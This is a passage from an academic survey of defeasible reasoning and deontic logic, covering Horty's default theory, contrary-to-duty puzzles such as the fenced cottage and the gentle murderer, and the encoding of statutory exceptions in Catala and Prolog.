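- δ3 is *not-about-son's-welfare*(δ2) → Out(δ2).

The proper scenario is {δ1, δ3}, so Colin should choose the private school, and the effect on public education is no reason against it. Similarly, a default *threat* → Out(*promise* → *lunch*) excludes the extorted promise as a reason to have lunch.

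Horty makes the link between exclusion and weakness an optional premise, because excluding a default only sometimes excludes weaker ones. An earlier version of his theory treated exclusion as an extreme loss of weight. It pushed an excluded default below a threshold of priority, which also excluded every weaker default. In Horty's counterexample, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. The captain's order is weaker than the major's, but it still stands, and the soldier should obey it. The threshold view looks better in a case about mathematicians. If an expert tells you that one mathematician is too unreliable to trust, you should also distrust a second who is even less reliable.

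Another dispute is whether a weak reason can exclude a strong one, which the philosopher John Pollock denied. Horty allows it, but suggests building protection into the stronger default when it should be immune. For example, a soldier's default to follow a major's order could be protected against a captain's order to ignore it.

### The order puzzle

Three officers appear again in a puzzle that Horty uses to test theories of priority. This time nobody excludes anything:

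- The captain orders that the heating be on in winter.
- The major, who outranks the captain, orders that the window stay shut in winter.
- The colonel, who outranks both, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on.

It is winter. The captain's default is δ1, the major's is δ2 and the colonel's is δ3, with δ1 < δ2 < δ3. In the scenario {δ1, δ3}, all three defaults are triggered and δ3 defeats δ2. The binding defaults are therefore δ1 and δ3, the same ones the scenario contains, so it is stable. The scenario {δ1, δ2} is not stable, because having the heating on triggers the colonel's order, which defeats the major's. {δ1, δ3} is the only stable scenario, so the soldier should turn on the heating and open the window.

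Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, gives an example with the same structure where this answer looks wrong. Your mother says if you drink, you must not drive. Your best friend says if you go to the party, you must do the driving. An acquaintance says if you go to the party, you must have a drink. You rank your mother first and the acquaintance last, and you go to the party. Hansen thinks you should clearly drive and refuse the drink, but under Horty's definitions you should drink and leave your friend without a driver.

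*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) turns the competing answers into three general procedures, called Reduction, Greedy and Optimization. Reduction agrees with Horty here, and Optimization agrees with Hansen:

| Procedure | In the barracks | Whose order loses | At the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Heating on, window open | The major's | Drink, don't drive |
| Greedy | Heating on, window shut | The colonel's | Drink and drive |
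| Optimization | Heating off, window shut | The captain's | Drive, don't drink |

Greedy repeatedly applies the strongest order whose premise holds and whose conclusion is still possible. At first only the captain's and the major's orders apply, so the soldier shuts the window and then turns on the heating. By the time the colonel's order applies, it is too late to obey it, even though the colonel has the highest rank. Greedy therefore follows the sequence in which the orders take effect at the expense of rank.

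Optimization starts with the highest-ranking officer's order and keeps each further order that the soldier can obey together with those already kept. The soldier can obey both the colonel and the major if the heating stays off, so the captain's order is dropped. Rank seems to support this answer, but a defender of Horty's answer can object that nobody ordered the heating off. The captain's order doesn't directly contradict either of the others. Only the major and the colonel disagree about the window, and the colonel prevails by rank.

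Much of the disagreement is about whether a conditional order also works in reverse. Your mother objects to combining drinking and driving, so if you have to drive, you have to stay sober. But Hansen's order to show your driving licence if the police stop you does not require someone without a licence to avoid being stopped. Under Optimization, the colonel's order works like your mother's, while Horty reads it like the one about the licence. The arrow notation is the same for both kinds of order, so a single procedure may not suit every conditional norm.

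### Dancy's case against principles

Horty and Hansen disagree about how ranked principles interact, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that morality needs principles at all. His view, moral particularism, rests mainly on holism about reasons, the claim that a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. For example, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. In ethics, a promise normally counts in favour of keeping it, but an extorted promise does not. Dancy concludes that if reasons vary in this way, principles such as "promises count in favour of keeping them" are false, because they assign a promise the same force in every case.

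Horty accepts much of Dancy's holism but argues that principles explain the variation Dancy takes as evidence against them. A default can stay the same while its premise gains or loses its status as a reason. The rule *promise* → *lunch* belongs to the theory whether or not anyone made a threat, but the promise is a reason only when nothing excludes the rule. In the drug case, a rule about the drug excludes the default that takes us from looking red to being red. Another default, whose premise includes both the red look and the drug, supports the conclusion that the thing is blue.

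A particularist can object that Horty's second default wrongly makes the drug part of your reason for thinking that the thing is blue. On Dancy's view, your reason is how the thing looks, and the drug only enables the look to count as a reason. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, draw the same distinction with a promise to have lunch. Your reason to go is that you promised. Being able to go is not part of that reason, although you would have no reason to go if you were unable.

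Horty's reply also shows only that holism and principles are compatible, not that there are enough principles to cover every case. Dancy holds that there is no limit to the number of properties that can matter on some occasion. If he is right, any list of defaults and excluders that a person could learn will leave out some cases. Holism alone does not establish Dancy's claim, so he needs a separate argument for it, but Horty's logic does not refute it.

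Particularists hold that any feature can be a reason in the right context, so they have trouble explaining why pain matters more than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Dancy answers that some reasons "arrive switched on", though circumstances can switch them off, while others need something to switch them on. McKeever and Ridge reply that the two descriptions are interchangeable. One can say that sadism switches pleasure off as a reason, or that the absence of sadism is needed to switch it on.

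Default logic does separate the two descriptions, since a reasoner has to establish a premise but may ignore an excluder until evidence of it turns up. McKeever and Ridge argue that this difference in what a reasoner needs to know is too weak for the particularist's purposes. Horty has no formal answer to the shoelace example either, since a default theory could include a rule about shoelaces. Nair and Horty acknowledge that a logic of reasons need not settle which reasons there are.

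### Weights or built-in exceptions

Philosophers who accept principles disagree about their form. On the contributory view, each principle adds a consideration, and the strongest prevails. On the hedged view, each principle contains an "unless" clause. Knoks models both views and applies them to a case where keeping a dinner promise conflicts with rescuing a drowning child. In the contributory model, the rule for rescuing outweighs the rule for promises. In the hedged model, the rule for promises doesn't apply, because it reads "if you promised to dine, you ought to dine, unless a child is drowning".

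Knoks proves that every contributory model has an equivalent hedged one. The hedged model adds to each rule's "unless" clause the premise of every contrary rule that is at least as strong. The two models then give the same results about what counts as a reason, what defeats it and what you ought to do. A hedged model can also be translated into a contributory one if its hedges mention only the premises of contrary rules. An extorted promise needs a different kind of hedge, because the threat is not the premise of a competing duty. Knoks covers it with a mixed model, in which rules have both weights and hedges.

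The equivalence holds for a fixed list of rules. Someone who discovers a new duty can add it to a ranked theory by stating the duty and its place in the ranking, but in a hedged theory they have to revise every rule that the new duty can override. The models are also too simple for the order puzzle, because only facts can trigger a rule in them, and the heating is on only because of the captain's order. They do not handle the twins well either. In the contributory model, two equally strong contrary rules cancel each other, so you have no duty to dine with anyone.

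Knoks and Streit, in *Beyond reasons and obligations*, extend Horty's approach to acts that involve personal sacrifice. In their example, Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building. You can easily save either of them, but you would lose your legs if you saved both. If keeping your legs were an ordinary reason, you would be forbidden to save both if it outranked the other reasons, and required to save both if it ranked below them. Neither seems right. Knoks and Streit therefore distinguish reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it, and they treat keeping your legs as the second kind. In their model, you must save at least one person and may stop there, although you ought to save both in the weaker sense of "ought".

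All these models start with the defaults already in place. Thomason complains that nobody has a good account of how people learn defaults, or of how to tell evidence against a default from an exception to it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) approach the problem with artificial agents that learn by trial and reward. The agent works out its obligations from one of Horty's default theories and improves the theory through feedback on particular cases. This feedback can teach the agent to rescue the child, but it may not show whether the drowning outweighs the promise or excludes it. The agent would act the same way at the pond in both cases, and would differ only in whether it later apologised for missing lunch.

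## A fence at a seaside cottage: telling an exception from a violation

A promise that gives way to a rescue still leaves you owing your friend an explanation. Some norms give way more completely. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, discuss these regulations for holiday cottages:

1. Cottages must not have a fence.
2. If a cottage has one anyway, the fence must be white.
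3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

Rule 3 is an exception to rule 1, so the owner of a fenced cottage by the sea violates no rule. Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when someone has violated another obligation. An inland owner with a white fence obeys rule 2 but still violates rule 1 and has to pay any fine for doing so, even if the fence looks exactly like the one by the sea. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, had already used the example to distinguish exceptions from violations.

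### How specificity erases the violation

Write O(B|A) for "given A, it ought to be that B", and ⊤ for a statement that is always true, so that O(B|⊤) is an unconditional duty. Let f mean that there is a fence and w that it is white. Logicians often replace the permission in rule 3 with a duty, which makes the conflict easier to state. In one version, a cottage next to a cliff (c) must have a white fence:

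- O(¬f|⊤), the ban
- O(w ∧ f|f), the rule about colour
- O(w ∧ f|c), the rule about cliffs

A simple principle of specificity lets O(B′|A′) override O(B|A) if B and B′ contradict each other and A′ describes a narrower class of cases than A. The cliff rule meets both conditions against the ban, because a white fence contradicts having no fence and cottages next to a cliff are a subclass of all cottages. But the colour rule meets them too, because cottages with a fence are also a subclass of all cottages. A logic that uses this principle therefore withdraws the ban in both cases. The inland owner then complies with the only remaining rule, and any owner could make a fence legal by painting it white.

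In *Detachment in Normative Systems*, Parent and van der Torre (2017) add a third test, that B must be consistent with A′. Having no fence is consistent with being next to a cliff, so the cliff rule still overrides the ban. The colour rule fails the test and does not override the ban, because having no fence is inconsistent with having one. Its condition is a breach of the ban, which marks it as a contrary-to-duty rule. With this test, O(¬f|f) follows for the inland cottage, but O(¬f|f ∧ c) does not for the one on the cliff. O(¬f|f) means that the fence is a violation, though it looks odd as advice because the fence is already there.

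### Cancelled and overshadowed duties

In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) use two kinds of defeasibility to tell an exception from a violation. An exception cancels a duty, while a violation only overshadows it, so the duty is still in force although the person can no longer act on it. In a 1997 thesis, van der Torre points out that even after someone has robbed you, it remains true that you ought not to have been robbed. By contrast, once we know that penguins cannot fly, there is no point in adding that this penguin normally can.

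The thesis then divides the cases in which one norm overrides another, which gives three kinds of defeat:

| What defeats the duty | Example | What happens to the duty |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that violates it | A white fence inland | Overshadowed |
| A more specific norm | A fence next to a cliff | Cancelled |
| A weightier norm | A lunch promise and a rescue | Cancelled as an actual duty, overshadowed as a prima facie duty |

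The difference between the last two rows matters when someone also breaks the overriding norm. In an example from Parent and van der Torre, you should not take a child's unattended bike, but if an elderly neighbour collapses, you should take it and go to call for help. If you take the bike and don't call, the ban on taking it applies again, which logicians call reinstatement. Suppose the owner of the cottage on the cliff puts up a black fence. The owner has broken the rules about colour and cliffs, and has also broken the ban on fences if it is reinstated. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, van der Torre and Tan (2013) treat the cliff as cancelling the ban completely, so it is not reinstated. They reserve reinstatement for prima facie duties such as promises.

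### Chisholm's neighbours and the gentle murderer

Contrary-to-duty obligations posed problems for deontic logic long before anyone combined them with exceptions. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle in 1963. In it, a man ought to go to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go.

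With g for going and t for telling, a natural translation into standard deontic logic runs into a contradiction, as the promise and the apology did in the first section:

1. O g
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O ¬t
4. ¬g
5. O t (from lines 1 and 2, by the distribution axiom)
6. O ¬t (from lines 3 and 4)

The consistency axiom rules out lines 5 and 6 together. Rewriting line 2 as g → O t removes the contradiction, but the new line already follows from line 4, since an implication with a false premise is true. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) also removes it, but that version follows from line 1. Either change makes one of Chisholm's sentences redundant, and none of them seems redundant in English.

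James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer, from 1984, needs fewer steps. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if Smith does kill Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. Smith kills Jones. Let k stand for killing and g now for killing gently:

1. O ¬k
2. k → O g
3. k
4. O g (from lines 2 and 3)
5. O k (from line 4, because killing gently implies killing)

So Smith ought to kill Jones, which contradicts line 1. The same steps show that an inland owner who ought to have a white fence ought to have a fence.

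Several remedies that work for Chisholm's puzzle fail here. The man's duty to go and his duty to tell may concern different times, but a killing and its gentleness happen at the same time. Prakken and Sergot also reject giving up the rule behind line 5, that whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory too, because someone told not to kill must be able to infer that strangling is forbidden.

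Another remedy is to let the contrary-to-duty rule override the primary one. In Chisholm's case, "if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell" would defeat the duty to tell, because its condition is more specific. Van der Torre argues that this gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Without that rule, the duty to go and the duty to tell if he goes would still together imply that the man ought to tell. Nothing would override this duty if he stayed at home, so he ought then to announce a visit he won't make. The duty to tell should lapse because it depended on his going, whether or not another rule forbids telling.

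Standard deontic logic divides worlds into those where every obligation is met and those where at least one is not. Any world where the cottage has a fence belongs to the second group, whatever the fence's colour. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) identifies the same problem and concludes that a logic needs several levels of preference, so that breaking one rule can be better than breaking two.

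### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic supplies these levels. It uses two-place obligations O(B|A) together with a ranking of possible worlds from better to worse, an approach that goes back to Bengt Hansson (1969) and David Lewis (1974). O(B|A) is true if A is possible and B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. For an inland cottage, the ranking is:

1. no fence
2. a white fence
3. a fence of another colour

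The best worlds overall have no fence, so O(¬f|⊤) is true. The best worlds with a fence have a white one, so O(w ∧ f|f) is also true. The two duties don't conflict because they concern different sets of worlds. Forrester's case has the same three levels, with no killing ranked first, then gentle killing, then other killing. For Chisholm's case, it is enough to rank going and telling first, and staying home without telling above staying home and telling.

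Prakken and Sergot call these duties contextual. A murderer who is choosing a method takes the killing as settled, and the duty to kill gently applies in that context. The legislator doesn't have to take the killing as settled, so the ban on killing remains.

The logic avoids contradictions partly by allowing fewer inferences. O(B|A) and the truth of A do not together imply that B ought to be the case. So in this logic, Chisholm's man has no unconditional duty to keep quiet, even though he stays at home. He does have an unconditional duty to tell, which follows from his duty to go and his duty to tell if he goes. To get useful advice, he has to decide for himself that his staying at home is settled, and look only at the worlds where he stays.

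The logic also cannot represent a violation in the context where it occurs. Since the best worlds with a fence all have a fence, O(f|f) is true and O(¬f|f) is false. An inspector can still find the breach by combining O(¬f|⊤) with the fact that there is a fence.

The ranking also puts too few limits on contrary-to-duty rules. Suppose there is a duty not to offer anyone cigarettes, and a legislator adds that whoever kills must first offer the victim one. Dyadic logic allows any such pair of rules. Prakken and Sergot think there is a reading on which the two rules conflict, because rules for murderers should depart from the ideal only as far as the murder requires. The ban on offering cigarettes can still apply to the choice of how to kill, though the ban on killing can't. Prakken and Sergot tried to add conditions to the ranking to capture this, and concluded that standard techniques were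 not enough.

### Eating asparagus with your fingers

Horty's example about table manners contains exceptions but no violations. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, sets out its three rules:

- You ought not to eat with your fingers.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
- If your host serves you asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

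Picking up asparagus breaks no rule and needs no repair. The difficulty is deciding which rules still apply to asparagus. If the ban on fingers were the only rule, a child would rightly assume that it covered asparagus. Once we add the third rule, the ban no longer applies to asparagus, but the rule about napkins still should. A logic therefore has to extend general rules to special cases unless a more specific rule conflicts with them. Dyadic logic by itself doesn't do this, since O(B|⊤) does not in general imply O(B|A).

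It also implies that your host ought not to serve you asparagus, a duty that nobody intended. If one of the best worlds overall contained asparagus, it would also be among the best asparagus worlds, so the diner there would eat with fingers. But nobody eats with fingers in the best worlds overall, so none of them contains asparagus. By the same argument, cottages ought not to stand next to cliffs. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

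For some duties, the conclusion is less absurd. Parent and van der Torre describe a guest who has promised to attend a birthday party but doesn't want to go. The guest leaves the coffee machine on at home, and later uses the danger of a fire as an excuse to leave the party early. Most people would say that the guest ought not to have created the emergency. Creating an exception to a promise can be wrong because the promise keeps its force, whereas serving asparagus wrongs nobody because the ban on eating with fingers has no force once asparagus is served.

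### A second ranking for what is normal

The fallacy arises because one ranking represents both bad situations and unusual ones. Tan and van der Torre (1995), in *DefDiode*, propose separate rankings for ideality (how good a world is) and normality. A cottage with an illegal fence is then normal but bad, and a cottage next to a cliff is unusual but may be perfectly good.

In their later update semantics, van der Torre and Tan build both rankings step by step, starting with all worlds equal:

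1. The ban makes worlds without a fence better than worlds with one.
2. The rule about cliffs conflicts with this, so the logic makes all worlds with a cliff less normal. Among those worlds, it removes the preference for no fence and ranks having a fence higher.
3. The rule about colour ranks white fences above others. This conflicts with nothing, so the logic adds no new level of normality.

To check the ban, the logic compares only the most normal worlds with a fence to the most normal worlds without one. None of these worlds contains a cliff, so the ban holds in general, and a fence away from any cliff violates it.

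Suppose an inspector knows only that a cottage has a white fence. Van der Torre and Tan treat the fence as a violation unless the facts trigger a more specific rule that overrides the ban. They argue that the law should give offenders as little opportunity as possible to plead that their case was exceptional. This presumption works well for cottages, because an owner can easily point to a cliff. It is harsher on someone who acted in self-defence without witnesses, and it conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

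Checking an inference with this method can also take a lot of computation. The logic accepts all the rules only if general ones come before their exceptions, so a check can require trying every order, and ten rules have 3,628,800 possible orders.

Parent's method also uses two rankings but doesn't depend on the order of the rules. The user states separately what is normal, for example that people normally don't eat asparagus. A world's goodness depends on which rules it violates, and a general rule doesn't count as violated where a more specific one overrides it. The napkin rule therefore still applies to asparagus, but the ban on fingers doesn't. The ban still holds in general, and there is no duty to avoid asparagus. Parent's explanation and formal definition give different results for the black fence on the cliff. Parent explains that someone escapes the general rule by complying with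 the more specific one, which means the black fence breaks the ban. But the formal definition requires only that the specific rule's condition be true, so under that definition the fence doesn't break the ban.

### Computing the output for both cottages

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic around 2000 as an alternative to ranking worlds. A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that if a is true, x is obligatory. The logic takes facts as input and returns duties as output. In the version Parent uses, the output is everything that follows from the facts and the norms when the norms are read as ordinary implications.

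An inland fence would make this output contradictory, so Makinson and van der Torre add constraints. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find every largest possible set of norms whose output is consistent with the constraints. Parent's constraints are the facts themselves, because nobody can undo what has already happened.
2. Compute the output of each of these sets.
3. Keep what all the outputs have in common.

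Let s mean that the cottage is by the sea. Rule 3 is only a permission, so it adds no duty and simply limits the ban:

- n1 = (¬s, ¬f)
- n2 = (f, w ∧ f)

Suppose that each cottage has a fence whose colour we don't yet know:

| | Inland | By the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | ¬s, f | s, f |
| Norms whose conditions are met | n1 and n2 | n2 |
| Largest consistent set | {n2} | {n1, n2} |
| Output, apart from the facts | The fence must be white | The fence must be white |
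| Norms already violated | n1 | None |

The outputs are the same, although only the inland owner has broken a rule. The constraints remove the ban inland because nobody can now comply with it, and this also removes the record of the violation. Parent and van der Torre think a good method should keep a duty in the output after someone violates it. To meet this standard, an inspector also has to run the unconstrained test in the last row, looking for norms whose conditions the facts meet and whose conclusions the facts contradict. The inspector can still use the constrained output to tell the owner which paint to buy.

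The seaside result depends on taking rule 2 literally. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which applies answer set programming to the same regulations, reads rule 2 as applying only when someone has violated rule 1. On this reading, seaside fences may be any colour. In the notation above, n2 becomes (¬s ∧ f, w ∧ f), and the output for the seaside cottage contains no duties.

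The calculation works because n1 already contains "not by the sea"; the constraints don't identify exceptions by themselves. The earlier example of the compulsory fence next to a cliff shows what happens without such a condition. Its norms can be written as (⊤, ¬f), (f, w ∧ f) and (c, w ∧ f). If the owner of a cottage on a cliff hasn't built anything yet, there are two largest consistent sets of norms. One contains the ban and the rule about colour, and the other contains the rules about colour and cliffs. The rule about cliffs was meant to require a fence, but the outputs of the two sets have in common only that there must be either no fence or a white one.

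Parent gets the intended answer by adding to each norm's condition the negated condition of every norm that overrides it. The ban becomes (¬c, ¬f), and the owner on the cliff must build a white fence. But, as with strict rules that list their exceptions, the ban now applies only once someone has established that there is no cliff.

### Building exceptions in or adding duties to default logic

The systems with two rankings are special logics, which build exceptions into the logic of obligation. Combined systems instead add deontic operators to an existing non-monotonic logic. A project report by Schobbens (1996), in *Deontic reasoning*, summarises a comparison of the two approaches. The comparison used Horty's work as its case study of a special logic, and its example of a combined system extended Reiter's default logic with deontic operators. It found that special logics have inherent limitations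 that combined systems avoid.

One advantage of a combined system is that it can cover all the defaults a cottage inspector needs, which concern facts as well as duties. An example of a factual default is that a cottage advertised as having a beach is by the sea. Default logic can handle both kinds, while a logic made only for obligations needs further machinery for facts.

The choice of deontic logic still matters. Suppose we add standard deontic logic to Reiter's defaults and write the ban and the rule about colour as:

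⊤ : O ¬f [¬s]

f : O(w ∧ f) / O(w ∧ f)

By the sea, the bracket correctly blocks the ban. Inland, the two conclusions contradict each other, so there are two extensions. In one, the owner has violated the ban but has no duty about colour. In the other, the fence must be white but the ban no longer applies. Default logic therefore wrongly treats a violation as a conflict between norms, while the simple specificity principle wrongly treated it as an exception.

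Replacing the operators with dyadic ones removes the problem:

⊤ : O(¬f|⊤) [¬s]

O(w ∧ f|f)

The second line is now a premise. Inland, there is a single extension containing both duties, and the fence violates the ban. By the sea, the default for the ban doesn't apply, and the duty about colour remains. This approach uses the default for the exception and the ranking of worlds for the violation, which fits a second finding in Schobbens, that contrary-to-duty reasoning is not itself non-monotonic. Learning that there is a fence gives no reason to withdraw the ban.

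The same treatment works for asparagus. When the host serves it, the default for the ban on fingers no longer applies, so nothing implies that the host should have served something else. But the rule writer still has to put each exception in a bracket. Special logics can find such exceptions by comparing the conditions of the rules, which is an advantage for a long code. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) continues this line of work with a proof system that distinguishes between a ban on fences that is overridden by a dog owner's duty to have one and a ban that an owner has violated.

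Kayser and Nouioua's system, which treats duties as ordinary predicates in default logic, would also still count the inland fence as a violation. But its notation would not show that the duty to have a white fence is meant to limit the damage from breaking the ban.

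## Selling a home: tax rules and their exceptions written as a program

To write the cottage regulations in default logic, someone has to attach each exception to the rule it limits. Tax drafters often do much of this work themselves, because they state a general rule first and list its exceptions afterwards. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code follows this pattern. It lets people sell their main home without paying tax on some or all of the profit:

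- (a) The gain is not income if the seller owned the property and used it as a main home for at least two of the five years before the sale.
- (b)(1) The seller can exclude at most $250,000.
- (b)(2)(A) For a married couple filing a joint return, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the use requirement, and (b)(3) bars neither.
- (b)(2)(B) Other couples filing jointly add up the limits that each spouse would have if unmarried.
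- (b)(3) There is no exclusion for a seller who used it on another sale in the previous two years.
- (b)(4) A surviving spouse who has not remarried has a limit of $500,000 for two years after the death, if the couple met the conditions in (b)(2)(A) just before it.

In October 2025, the U.S. Code's *Exclusion of gain from sale of principal residence* still had both limits and the same three conditions for the higher one.

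In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) use section 121 to introduce a programming language for law. They chose it partly because a lawyer working with them considered it one of the hardest sections of the tax code. One difficulty is that programmers usually test for special cases first, while section 121 starts with the general case. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) then replaces a number in an earlier paragraph, and (b)(3) cancels the whole exclusion.

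In Catala, the programmer copies each paragraph of the law and writes the matching code directly below it. The compiler, the software that turns this code into a working program, finds the order for the calculations. The programmer also has to spell out what the drafters left implicit. For example, "2 years" means 730 days under a Treasury regulation, and the seller's periods of ownership and use don't have to overlap.

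### Exceptions first

Catala represents a rule and its exceptions as a default expression:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩

The e's are the exceptions, c is the condition of the general rule, and v is the value that the general rule gives. Each exception can be a default expression with exceptions of its own. The program evaluates the expression as follows:

1. It evaluates all the exceptions. An exception that does not apply returns an empty result, written ∅.
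2. If no exception applies, it tests c. The result is v if c is true and ∅ if c is false.
3. If exactly one exception applies, the result is the value of that exception, and the program never tests c.
4. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

Leaving aside the other paragraphs, the limit on the exclusion is:

⟨ ⟨ | qualifying couple :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

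Suppose a single seller gains $430,000. The inner expression has no exceptions and its condition is false, so it returns ∅. The outer condition is always true, so the limit is $250,000 and the remaining $180,000 is taxable. For a qualifying couple with the same gain, the inner expression returns $500,000. No other exception applies, so this is the limit and none of the gain is taxable.

The table adds two less fortunate sellers, and assumes a tax rate of 15% for illustration:

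| Seller with a gain of $430,000 | Excluded | Taxable | Tax at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $250,000 | $180,000 | $27,000 |
| Couple who both lived in the home for two years | $430,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Couple, only one of whom lived there for two years | $250,000 | $180,000 | $27,000 |
| Single, and used the exclusion on another home a year ago | $0 | $430,000 | $64,500 |

In the third row, (b)(2)(B) adds the two spouses' limits, $250,000 and zero, for a total of $250,000. In the fourth row, (b)(3) prevents paragraph (a) from applying, so the limit no longer matters.

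Catala's exceptions serve the same purpose as the justification in one of Reiter's defaults, but the program calculates each value from others it has already calculated, so it doesn't have to guess a set of conclusions and check it. Like the layered program for accident reports, it allows no circular definitions. Merigoux and colleagues had not come across a circular reference in any statute.

### When two exceptions apply

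Section 121 itself can produce a conflict. Suppose a woman's husband dies in March and she sells their home in July. She can still file a joint return for that year, so (b)(2)(A) can apply, and as a surviving spouse she also qualifies under (b)(4). If a programmer has written the two paragraphs as separate exceptions to the $250,000 limit, the program reports a conflict even though both exceptions give $500,000, because the 2021 version of the rules counts the exceptions that apply without comparing their values. The programmer can remove this conflict by making one paragraph an exception to the other.

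A clash between different amounts is more serious. Congress could add a $400,000 limit for homes in disaster areas without saying how it relates to the limit for couples. A qualifying couple in a disaster area with a gain of $430,000 would then owe tax on $30,000 under the new limit and on nothing under the old one. Reiter's logic would give two extensions, and a credulous reasoner could choose either. Catala gives no answer, which is safer for a tax office because the law doesn't settle which limit applies. However, the compiler accepts the code, and the conflict appears only when someone runs the program on such a couple.

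If Congress decides that the disaster limit should prevail, the programmer can nest it inside the limit for couples:

⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | disaster area :- $400,000⟩ | qualifying couple :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

A single seller in a disaster area also gets $400,000, because the program evaluates an exception before it tests the condition of the rule that the exception limits. That result is correct here, but the same order of evaluation can produce errors elsewhere. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor gives three rules on liability: people who culpably damage others are liable, people who are incapable are not, and incapacity is no excuse if it is the person's own fault. If a programmer nests these rules in the same way, with "liable" as the value of the innermost one, the program returns "liable" for a man who gets helplessly drunk but harms nobody. The third rule was meant only to disable the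 second, as Horty's exclusionary reasons do, but a Catala exception has to supply a value. Adding "and caused damage" to the innermost condition prevents the error.

The nesting also fixes the priorities in advance, whereas Horty's reasoner can argue about them. Merigoux and colleagues originally let the program compare priorities while running. They found this made the language almost impossible to explain, and that none of the American and French statutes they examined needed it.

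### From "unless" to a logic for statutes

The word "defeasible" comes from property law, where it describes an interest in land that certain events can end. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave it a wider meaning in a 1949 paper. He observed that students who have learned the conditions for a valid contract still have to learn "what can follow on the word 'unless'", such as fraud or duress. A claim can meet all the conditions and still fail, so the conditions alone don't completely define a contract. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls this perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility. Critics attacked other parts of Hart's paper, but according to Loui they found this part the most agreeable.

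Lawsky (2017), in *A Logic for Statutes*, argues that default logic also describes the structure of written statutes. Earlier writers had mostly traced legal defeasibility to new evidence or to exceptions that the law leaves unstated. Lawsky finds it in the text of the tax code, even when readers agree on what every word means. In her main example, interest is generally deductible. Personal interest is an exception, but home mortgage interest is still deductible within limits. To apply these provisions, a reader needs to know what each rule provides and which rule prevails.

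The legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón preferred to keep ordinary logic and write each exception into the rule it limits. He hoped to turn the law into axioms from which lawyers could deduce the answer to any case. Sartor objects that the rewritten rules would no longer show which considerations had prevailed over which. A court reconsidering an exception would have to return to the original text to learn why the exception was there.

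Keeping the original structure also makes amendments easy to follow. If Congress changes the $500,000 limit, a Catala programmer changes one number in the code directly below the amended paragraph. Catala started from Lawsky's argument, and she helped design the language.

### The abandoned infant

Programmers had translated a statute into logic long before Catala. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of a 1981 law on who is a British citizen into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the law's 73 pages in two months in 1983, without help from a lawyer. The complete translation had about 500 rules.

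Prolog uses negation as failure, which means that "not Q" holds if every attempt to show Q fails. This suits most exceptions. For example, section 11 of the Act made certain people citizens on the day it came into force, except those excluded by a later subsection. If the program cannot show that one of these people is excluded, it treats that person as a citizen. This relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false.

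The rule about abandoned babies is harder. A child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if at least one parent is a citizen or is settled there. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country meets these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". Leaving out the place and date of birth, the rule is:

The baby is a citizen if someone found the baby abandoned, and not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent].

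If both negations were ordinary ones, they would cancel out, and the baby would need proof of a qualifying parent. If both are negation as failure, the result is no better:

1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot show that either qualifies.
2. By negation as failure, "the baby was not born to a qualifying parent" holds.
3. The condition "not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent]" therefore fails.
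4. The program does not conclude that the baby is a citizen.

This is the opposite of what the Act intends. The outer "not" should mean that nobody has shown the contrary, and the inner one should require evidence that neither parent qualifies. Answer set programs, like the one for accident reports, have a separate symbol for each kind of negation:

`citizen(X) :- abandoned(X), not -qualifying_parent(X).`

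The version of Prolog that Sergot and colleagues used had only negation as failure, so they defined "was not born to a qualifying parent" as a positive statement that is true when both parents are known and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the program cannot prove this statement, and the baby is a citizen.

If the parents later turn out to be two tourists, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the baby is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this in the Act and thought that its drafters had not foreseen it. Retracting the conclusion is easy in a program, but a child who has grown up as a citizen would lose a great deal. The logic does not determine whether the law should allow that.

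The Act also refers to people who would have become citizens if they had not died. Sergot and colleagues wrote one set of rules for the living and another for the dead, which they found extremely tedious. Section 121 similarly refers to the limits that spouses would have if they had not married. Catala can handle this by running the single-seller rules once for each spouse and adding the results.

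### Who has to prove the exception

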